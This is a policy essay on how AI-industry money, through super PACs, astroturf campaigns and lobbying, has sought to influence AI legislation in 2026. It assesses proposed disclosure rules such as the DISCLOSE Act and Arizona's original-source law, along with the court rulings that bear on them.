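The results may apply better to state AI bills than to federal ones. A member of New Hampshire's 400-seat House represents about 3,500 people, while a member of Congress represents about 760,000. The essay *Writing Your Representatives*, which argues that contacting legislators is a neglected and effective tactic, acknowledges that federal members get more mail. Build American AI planned to organise 10,000 calls to Congress in a week. If spread evenly, that would be about 19 calls per office, which a busy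 office might hardly notice.

Mass email is also weaker evidence of public concern than it used to be. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* explains that a group can now produce 10,000 emails for about the same cost as 100. Form letters have flooded legislators' inboxes, and their staff have had to find new ways to process and interpret them. A thousand emails showed that a thousand people cared when each took some effort to write, but the form letters that the American Innovators Network offered through Facebook ads took very little. Bergan's email experiment dates from before 2009, so a campaign that repeated it today with form letters might get weaker results.

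Professional lobbyists did worse than constituents in a later set of experiments. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with lobbyists in two state legislatures and randomised which legislators received the lobbyists' policy information. In four experiments, the information had no detectable effect on the positions legislators took. In one of them, legislators responded to the same information when a legislative staffer provided it.

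That is a good reason not to assume that lobbying on AI bills worked just because companies paid for it. But persuading a legislator to support a bill is different from negotiating its wording with a governor's staff, as companies could do in New York. A lobbyist for Meta can also explain what a clause would cost the company, which a staffer may not know. Meta also gives money to campaigns and charities, and an experiment on policy information doesn't test the effect of those donations.

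### Hidden sponsors and donor labels

The staffer's success suggests why a company might want someone else to make its argument. Other researchers have studied how the public reacts to a disguised or unfamiliar sponsor.

In a 2011 experiment, Charles Cho and colleagues had people use websites about global warming that resembled those of either genuine environmental groups or industry-funded astroturf groups. People who used the astroturf sites became less certain about the causes of global warming and humans' role in it. The two kinds of site made different arguments, so the experiment does not show that the disguise caused these doubts. An oil company might have produced the same doubts under its own name. The main lesson for AI bills is probably that a campaign can succeed by making people unsure, without persuading them of a position.

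Experiments on donor disclosure better separate the effect of the message from the effect of the sponsor, because everyone sees the same ad and only the information about who paid for it varies. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found in 2013 that viewers may discount a group's attack ad when they know more about the financial interests behind it. In 2015, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that an attack from an unknown group was more effective than the same attack from a candidate, and that disclosing the group's donors reduced the difference.

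These results seem to conflict with those of Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who found no clear difference in effect between ads from candidates and ads from outside groups. One possible reason is that they used real ads, so the groups' ads also differed from the candidates' ads in content. Another is that almost all viewers could decide whether to believe an ad about Donald Trump without knowing its sponsor. The disclosure experiments may be a better guide to ads about AI bills, where both the subject and the sponsor are unfamiliar.

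Disclosure can only have this effect if viewers notice the label and have an opinion about whoever it names. Researchers can display donors' names long enough for everyone to read them, but a Facebook user may scroll past a "Paid for by" line in a second. Viewers who do read "Paid for by Build American AI" will probably have no opinion about that group.

There is some evidence from real decisions that organisations care who funds a campaign. A few child-safety groups left or refused to join OpenAI's coalition once they knew who was funding it. A charity's director has more reason to care about this than a television viewer does, because her organisation's name will appear on the coalition's list of members.

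### What voters say about AI money

In 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. Guardrails Alliance, which paid for the poll, was campaigning against candidates backed by the AI industry and had an interest in persuading candidates to refuse the industry's help.

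Candidates learned of the poll's findings through the press. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) compared AI money unfavourably with money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, and quoted a warning that candidates seek the industry's support "at their own peril".

A sponsor's interest doesn't make a poll wrong, and the result agrees with other polls in which most people distrust AI. But the three quarters who answered "less likely" can't all be counted as votes a candidate would lose over AI money, because that answer covers a voter who would change sides, one who would be slightly less enthusiastic about voting for the same person, and one who would never have supported that candidate. Respondents also give up nothing by expressing disapproval in a survey, while a Republican in Ohio who dislikes AI money may have to vote for a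 Democrat to act on that view.

Suppose 75 out of 100 voters give the "less likely" answer. Perhaps 40 of them already opposed the candidate, 33 would stay with their party anyway, and two would switch to the opponent. Those two voters would change the margin by four points, enough to decide a close race. So even with this poll result, AI money could seriously hurt some candidates and make no difference to most.

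Voters also have to find out about the money. Pollsters told respondents about it, but most of the super PACs' ads did not tell voters. An opponent can tell them, as Annie Andrews did in South Carolina, but that takes time and money that could go to another argument.

A better test would describe the same two candidates to all respondents, tell only half of them about the AI super PAC, and ask everyone which candidate they would choose. The difference between the two groups' answers would estimate how many votes the information changes. That estimate would still be too high for a real election, where many voters never hear about the super PAC.

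In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote, Gage reports. These answers are closer to a real decision because the respondents had just voted. But voters are not always good at explaining their own choices, and someone who cared a great deal about data centres might have voted the same way if they had not been an issue.

### Bills that legislators never write

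The industry's super PACs may have had their largest effect on legislators who decided not to propose anything. Early in the 2026 campaign, Democratic consultants advised candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups, which had amassed more than $300 million, according to the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*. People close to four campaigns confirmed that consultants gave this advice, even though the party's internal polls showed widespread support for tougher AI rules.

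The consultants' advice is better evidence of deterrence than a super PAC's boasts, since they had no reason to exaggerate the industry's power to their clients. They thought the risk of attack ads outweighed the benefit of taking a popular position. The experiments on ads suggest they may have been too cautious. But those experiments mostly involved famous candidates, and $8 million of attacks could do more damage to a candidate voters have never heard of. It is also unclear how many candidates took the advice.

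The super PAC Leading the Future endorsed Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, and one of its affiliates reported spending $275,555 to support her. Her spokesperson said that she had not sought the endorsement and had one of the strongest records in Congress on regulating AI. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports that both Hoyle and her spokesperson appeared to backtrack soon after a reporter asked the super PAC for comment. The article does not show that anyone threatened her, and she may simply have wanted to avoid offending either her voters or a group spending money to support her.

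The threat of paid campaigns looked weaker after the June primaries, when Axios judged that candidates who favoured AI safety rules had been "far from silenced". But candidates who run on AI safety are the least likely to be deterred. The threat may work better on a state legislator with no particular interest in AI, who might otherwise have sponsored a bill because a constituent asked.

Researchers could look for legislators who have been deterred from introducing strict AI bills when state legislatures start their new sessions in 2027. Legislators who hope to run for Congress have more to fear from a federal super PAC than colleagues who plan to stay in state office. If those hoping to run introduced noticeably fewer strict AI bills than before, and their colleagues did not, deterrence would be a likely explanation.

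## Proposals for wider disclosure and the objections to them

In January 2007, the US Senate voted 55–43 to remove a section on paid grassroots lobbying from its lobbying reform bill. The bill became law later that year without the section, so the Lobbying Disclosure Act still does not cover most of Build American AI's campaign for preemption. Reformers have proposed several other ways to show who pays for political messages, but most deal with elections, and many of the ads about AI bills did not mention a candidate.

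### Paid grassroots lobbying

The section the Senate removed would have required a firm to register if clients paid it $25,000 or more in a quarter to get the public to contact Congress. The firm would have had to name its clients and the issues, and estimate its spending, with a separate figure for advertising. Messages to fewer than 500 people or to a group's own members would not have counted. The American Civil Liberties Union and the National Right to Life Committee, which disagree on most issues, both opposed the section.

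A report under the 2007 section could have shown that Build American AI hired a firm and roughly what the firm spent. It would not have shown who gave Build American AI the money, because the firm would only have had to name its client. New York's lobbying law requires some groups to name their large funders. A federal law that required both disclosures would reveal much more about campaigns over AI bills than the 2007 section would have.

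### The DISCLOSE Act

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's DISCLOSE Act would require super PACs, nonprofits, companies and other organisations that spend more than $10,000 on elections to promptly name every donor who gave more than $10,000. According to *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Whitehouse's office, the bill would also stop groups from hiding a donor by passing the money through another organisation. Outside groups would have to identify their top funders in their ads, and the rules would cover online ads and ads that promote or attack a candidate without asking for a vote.

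Wider disclosure would probably expose many of the donors behind the ads for Alex Bores, since most of the money for those ads came from a nonprofit that does not name its contributors. But a group could set up a separate account for election spending and name only the donors to that account. This protects someone who gave to a nonprofit's research and never wanted to pay for campaign ads. It would also let a nonprofit fund the election account with money from donors who don't mind publicity and use everyone else's money for the rest of its work.

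An ad that attacks an AI bill without promoting or attacking a candidate would apparently fall outside the DISCLOSE Act. Democrats have introduced versions of the act since 2010, so it isn't a response to AI money in particular. Whitehouse's office justifies the current version by citing the growth of secret election spending to more than $1.9 billion in 2024. Representative Larson's office (2026) published a House text that emphasizes foreign money, citing a political consultant who offered to send a foreign national's $2 million to a super PAC through his own company.

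BillTrack50's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the Senate bill went to committee on 4 March, the day Whitehouse introduced it, and had gone no further by April. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. A 2022 version failed in the Senate 49–49, short of the 60 votes it needed, and the president could veto a new version.

In September 2026, the Campaign Legal Center responded to AI spending by recommending disclosure rules that make money easier to trace and stronger, better enforced rules to keep outside spending independent of candidates. It also recommended overturning the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend unlimited sums on elections. That would require a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal. It would limit super PACs but would not show who paid for an ad about a bill.

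### Arizona's original-source rule

In 2022, 72% of Arizona voters approved Proposition 211, the Voters' Right to Know Act. It tries to trace money back to whoever first earned it, however many groups it passes through. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026) sets out how the law works:

1. The law covers a group that uses donations to spend more than $50,000 on media in statewide campaigns in one election cycle, or more than $25,000 in other campaigns.
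2. The group must warn donors that it may use their money for campaign media and may have to name them. A donor can refuse. The group must wait 21 days before using the money, unless the donor agrees sooner in writing.
3. The group must report the original source of contributions above $5,000, and any intermediary that passed on more than $5,000.
4. Its ads must name at least its three largest original donors.

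An AI company might give $200,000 to a nonprofit, which passes it to a second nonprofit for television ads about a ballot measure on data centres. Under wider disclosure rules, the second nonprofit would have to report both the company and the first nonprofit, and its ads would probably name the company too. Under ordinary reporting rules, a viewer might find only the first nonprofit's name.

A nonprofit that passes money on must identify the original source only if the recipient asks in writing, and nothing expressly requires the recipient to ask, which the court called curious. The law also covers only election messages, so the same two nonprofits could spend the $200,000 on ads against a bill in the Arizona legislature without naming the company.

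### Suppliers, labels and ad archives

A new rule could also require super PACs to name the firms that ultimately do their work. The Campaign Legal Center argues that federal law already requires this when a pass-through company is merely an extension of the committee. A rule that applied to every agency could avoid disputes over which companies meet that description. California requires committees to report payments of $500 or more that their consultants and ad agencies make to others on their behalf.

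For issue ads and influencer posts, the obvious reform is a label that names the main funders as well as the group. The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 requires a label on ads about legislation, but the label names a donor only in some cases. Labels also have to name funders accurately. The campaign group The Tech Oversight Project attacked Build American AI for "undisclosed influencer ads" in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The headline names OpenAI as a funder of the network, but the disclosed gifts came from the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. On the known facts, a label reading "Major funding from OpenAI" would therefore be wrong, and most TikTok users would learn little from one that named Brockman instead.

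The Honest Ads Act, which senators first introduced in 2017 and Congress has never passed, would standardise ad archives. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly American visitors would have to keep a public file on anyone who spends more than $500 a year on political ads. The file would include ads about a "national legislative issue of public importance", so it would cover an ad about a federal AI bill even if the ad named no politician. Google's archive leaves such ads out. The file would record the buyer, though not necessarily the buyer's donors.

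### What courts have said about lobbying

Courts usually judge compulsory disclosure by a test called exacting scrutiny. The disclosure must be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest, and the rule must be narrowly tailored to serve that interest.

*United States v. Harriss* (1954) is the most helpful case for requiring reports on grassroots lobbying. The Supreme Court upheld a federal lobbying law, but only after reading it narrowly to cover direct communication with Congress, including pressure that lobbyists exert through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". It thought Congress could ask who was being hired, who was paying and how much. An organised form letter against an AI bill fits the Court's description of a letter campaign well. *Harriss* gives much less support for requiring reports on ads that try to change people's opinions without asking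 them to contact anyone, because such ads fall outside that description.

In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the rule that requires associations to name members who help fund and direct their lobbying. The National Association of Manufacturers had argued that disclosure could lead to boycotts and other reprisals against its members. The decision suggests that Congress could require more disclosure from trade associations that lobby on AI.

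In *Citizens Union v. Attorney General of New York* (2019), a federal district court struck down two New York disclosure rules. One required a 501(c)(4) that spent more than $10,000 a year on certain messages about officials or legislation to disclose donors of $1,000 or more. The other covered charities that gave staff time or other help to a 501(c)(4) that lobbied. The court thought the rules covered too much ordinary discussion of public issues and were too weakly connected to any important state interest.

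The decision is a serious problem for a law that would require donors' names on every issue ad about AI. But a trial court's ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and New York's separate rule on disclosing who funds lobbying remains in force. A law would be easier to defend in court if it covered only paid messages that concern a particular bill and ask people to contact an official.

### Elections, donor lists and platforms

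Donors' right to privacy comes from *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had demanded the names of the civil rights group's members in the state, and the group showed that exposed members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Supreme Court ruled that the state had no interest strong enough to justify the demand. The ruling supports exemptions for donors in danger, and it could also be used to challenge any rule that requires an advocacy group to hand over a list of all its supporters.

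*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) protects anonymous speech by individuals. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only by "concerned parents and tax payers". The Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature. A disclosure law should therefore exempt a parent who prints her own leaflets about chatbots. An influencer who takes thousands of dollars to read a nonprofit's script is in a different position, but *McIntyre* does not settle what a law could require him to disclose.

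*Citizens United* (2010) allowed unlimited corporate spending on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure requirements. The Court held that the government could require ads for a film about Hillary Clinton to state who was responsible for them, even though the ads did not ask people to vote for or against her. That strongly supports funder labels and the DISCLOSE Act's rules for election ads. The Court also noted that it had upheld disclosure by lobbyists, which helps the case for requiring reports on grassroots lobbying, although the ads in *Citizens United* were not about a bill.

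*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made it harder for states to demand charities' donor lists. EPIC's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Becerra (Harris)* explains that California required charities to give the attorney general the names of donors of $5,000 or more. In its brief to the Supreme Court, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2021) argued that such a rule had to be narrowly tailored. The Court agreed and struck the rule down by six votes to three. California wanted the lists to detect fraud but had rarely used them for that, and it had failed to keep them confidential.

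*Bonta* makes it risky to publish the donor names on every nonprofit's tax return, because that would expose people whose money never paid for a political message. Arizona's rule is easier to defend because it traces the money a group spends on campaign media and lets donors refuse to have their money used that way. In 2026 the Supreme Court held in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that a nonprofit can sue over a state subpoena for its donors' names, but it did not decide which disclosure laws are valid.

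Ad archives raise a different problem because platforms have to keep them. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required many websites to publish who had bought their political ads and for how much, and to keep records for state inspectors. A group of newspapers sued, and in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) a federal appeals court ruled in their favor. The court feared that websites would refuse political ads to avoid the extra duties, and Google had already stopped selling them in Maryland. The ruling covered only the newspapers, so a law limited to the largest platforms might survive. Such a law could still drive those platforms out of political advertising, as the EU's rules did.

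### The latest rulings on Arizona's law

The Arizona Supreme Court upheld most of Proposition 211 on 29 June 2026. Two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors had asked it to strike down the whole law under the state constitution. The court rejected that request and the donors' privacy claims, but it sent the challengers' narrower claim that the law violates their own right to speak freely back to the trial court. According to *Arizona Supreme Court upholds dark money law* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2026), the remaining question is whether exposing donors discourages them from taking part.

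Both sides welcomed the result. In Holtzman Vogel's *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed*, the challengers' lawyers emphasised the surviving claim. On the other side, Campaign Legal Center published *Major Victory for Election Transparency as Arizona Disclosure Law is Upheld*. The Center had a stake in the result, since it had set out nine years earlier to design this kind of law and had defended Proposition 211 in court.

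The Arizona Supreme Court also narrowed the law, ruling that the state cannot publish the name of a donor who never had a chance to refuse. This addressed the challengers' worry about a churchgoer whose gift reaches a political group without her knowledge. The ruling is fair to such donors, but the law does not say who must contact donors further up the chain. An intermediary that failed to ask its donors might keep their names out of the public report, unless the state's election commission closes this gap.

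Two other cases were pending when last reported. In February a trial judge struck down a clause that shielded the commission's rules from the legislature, but left the rest of the law in place. The Citizens Clean Elections Commission's *Notice of Public Meeting and Possible Executive Session* (2026) includes the judge's decision. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Montenegro et al. v. Fontes et al* (2026) shows that the appeal was on the court's docket on 1 June.

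The federal case matters more to other states, because the challengers in the Arizona Supreme Court made no claim under the US Constitution. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona dismissed a First Amendment challenge in *Americans for Prosperity v. Meyer* in 2024. The court found the law narrowly tailored, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Transparency for Arizona Voters Gets a Win in Federal Court*. The challengers appealed, and the timeline in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation v. Meyer* ends in May 2025 without a decision.

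The US Supreme Court may change disclosure rules nationwide. In August 2026, Upper Midwest Law Center and Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Brief for Amici Curiae* (2026) supported a petition asking the Court to hear a policy group's case against Alaska's campaign finance regulator.

### Harassment and the cost of compliance

Disclosure can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The Arizona nonprofits say they have suffered harassment and intimidation over their views, and the anonymous donors say they will give less if the state can publish their names. In the AI debate, the most sympathetic example might be an engineer who wants to give $20,000 to a group that supports regulating her employer. Her employer could find her name in a searchable database when she next asked for a promotion, as could another developer if she applied for a job there.

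Thresholds protect small donors but not this engineer, whose gift exceeds both Arizona's $5,000 threshold and the DISCLOSE Act's $10,000 one. Arizona also exempts donors if disclosure would probably expose them or their families to "a serious risk of physical harm", but that doesn't cover losing a job. In constitutional cases, courts have also recognised threats, harassment and reprisals. An exemption that wide would protect her better, though someone would have to decide which fears were justified.

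It would be much harder to justify secrecy for the largest donors. Protecting them from violence does not require shielding them from criticism. Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future were public, and objections from OpenAI's staff helped persuade him to cancel another $25 million. An opponent of disclosure could call that pressure on his political speech, but his employees were also using their own right to speak about a gift large enough to affect dozens of congressional races.

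Small organisations also object to the burden of compliance. Americans for Prosperity told the Arizona courts that Proposition 211 imposes "onerous administrative burdens" on people throughout the country. A national charity may have to write to a donor in Ohio because some of her money could pay for an ad in Phoenix. The Institute for Free Speech objects that the law covers more people, more speech and a longer period than earlier laws. A group needs much the same legal advice whether it spends $60,000 or $60 million, so the cost falls most heavily on smaller groups.

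The 21-day wait can also be an obstacle. Three dissenting justices feared that it would silence a group that decided to buy ads in the last three weeks before an election. The majority replied that a group can get a donor's written consent when it receives the gift. An extra line on the donation form would do this for new gifts, but not for money already in the bank from donors who are slow to answer. The commission also issues advisory opinions, and its rules protect anyone who follows one in good faith. That should spare some small groups the cost of a lawyer.

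Higher thresholds would help small groups more, but they would also exempt some campaigns that matter. The AI Alliance spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on its ads against New York's RAISE Act, which is below Arizona's thresholds and probably too little to have triggered the 2007 section. A $10,000 threshold would have covered those ads, but also many parents' groups and local charities.

### Judging the funder, and evading the rules

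Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who paid to spread it. Opponents of the RAISE Act, for example, said its standard for an unreasonable risk was vague, and knowing who bought the ad doesn't show whether they were right. If voters learn to look for a funder's name first, they may never read the argument. Supporters of AI regulation have reason to worry about this too, because their opponents often dismiss them as a front for Anthropic or a few philanthropists.

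The objection is strongest when people can check an argument for themselves. Few viewers can check whether a bill will put 400,000 jobs at risk, so they have to decide how much to trust whoever made the claim, and the sponsor's interest is relevant to that decision.

Disclosure laws can also catch only inexperienced groups. A wealthy network can hire lawyers, form new companies in Delaware and separate its accounts before it spends anything, while a local group that misses a deadline has no such help. Leading the Future's network sent more than $30 million through new companies while the FEC lacked the commissioners to act on a complaint. New reporting duties would not have changed that without a working regulator.

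Arizona's law deals with part of this problem by making a group that hides a contribution pay one to three times the hidden amount. Concealing a $12.5 million gift could therefore cost between $12.5 million and $37.5 million, while a mistake involving $6,000 could cost no more than $18,000. Voters can also bring complaints and civil actions, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the commission. If a national law set similar penalties, a large group would find it harder to treat them as a business expense.

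### Testing the proposals

The table shows how each proposal would apply to three facts that the present rules left hidden or hard to find, assuming that Congress extended the state rules nationwide. OpenAI's role in the March 2026 emails to child-safety groups would be the hardest to disclose under these proposals, because the emails sought endorsements for general principles and did not mention a ballot measure. A more direct solution would be a law requiring consultants who are paid to collect endorsements to name their client and its main funder, so that charities would not have to ask.

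| Proposal | Who gave Build American AI money for ads about a bill? | Which firms made Think Big's election ads? | Would the March emails have named OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassroots reports, as in the 2007 section | No, only the group's name | No | No |
| Grassroots reports that also name large funders, as in New York | Yes, if the ads count as lobbying | No | No; a later report might, if the emails counted as lobbying |
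| DISCLOSE Act | No, unless the money also pays for election spending | No | No |
| Arizona's original-source rule | No, unless the money also pays for campaign media | No | No |
| Reports of ultimate suppliers | No | Yes | No |
| Funder names on issue ads and influencer posts | Yes, for the largest donors | No | Only if the rule also covered emails to organisations |
| Standard public ad archives | No, only the group's name | No | No |
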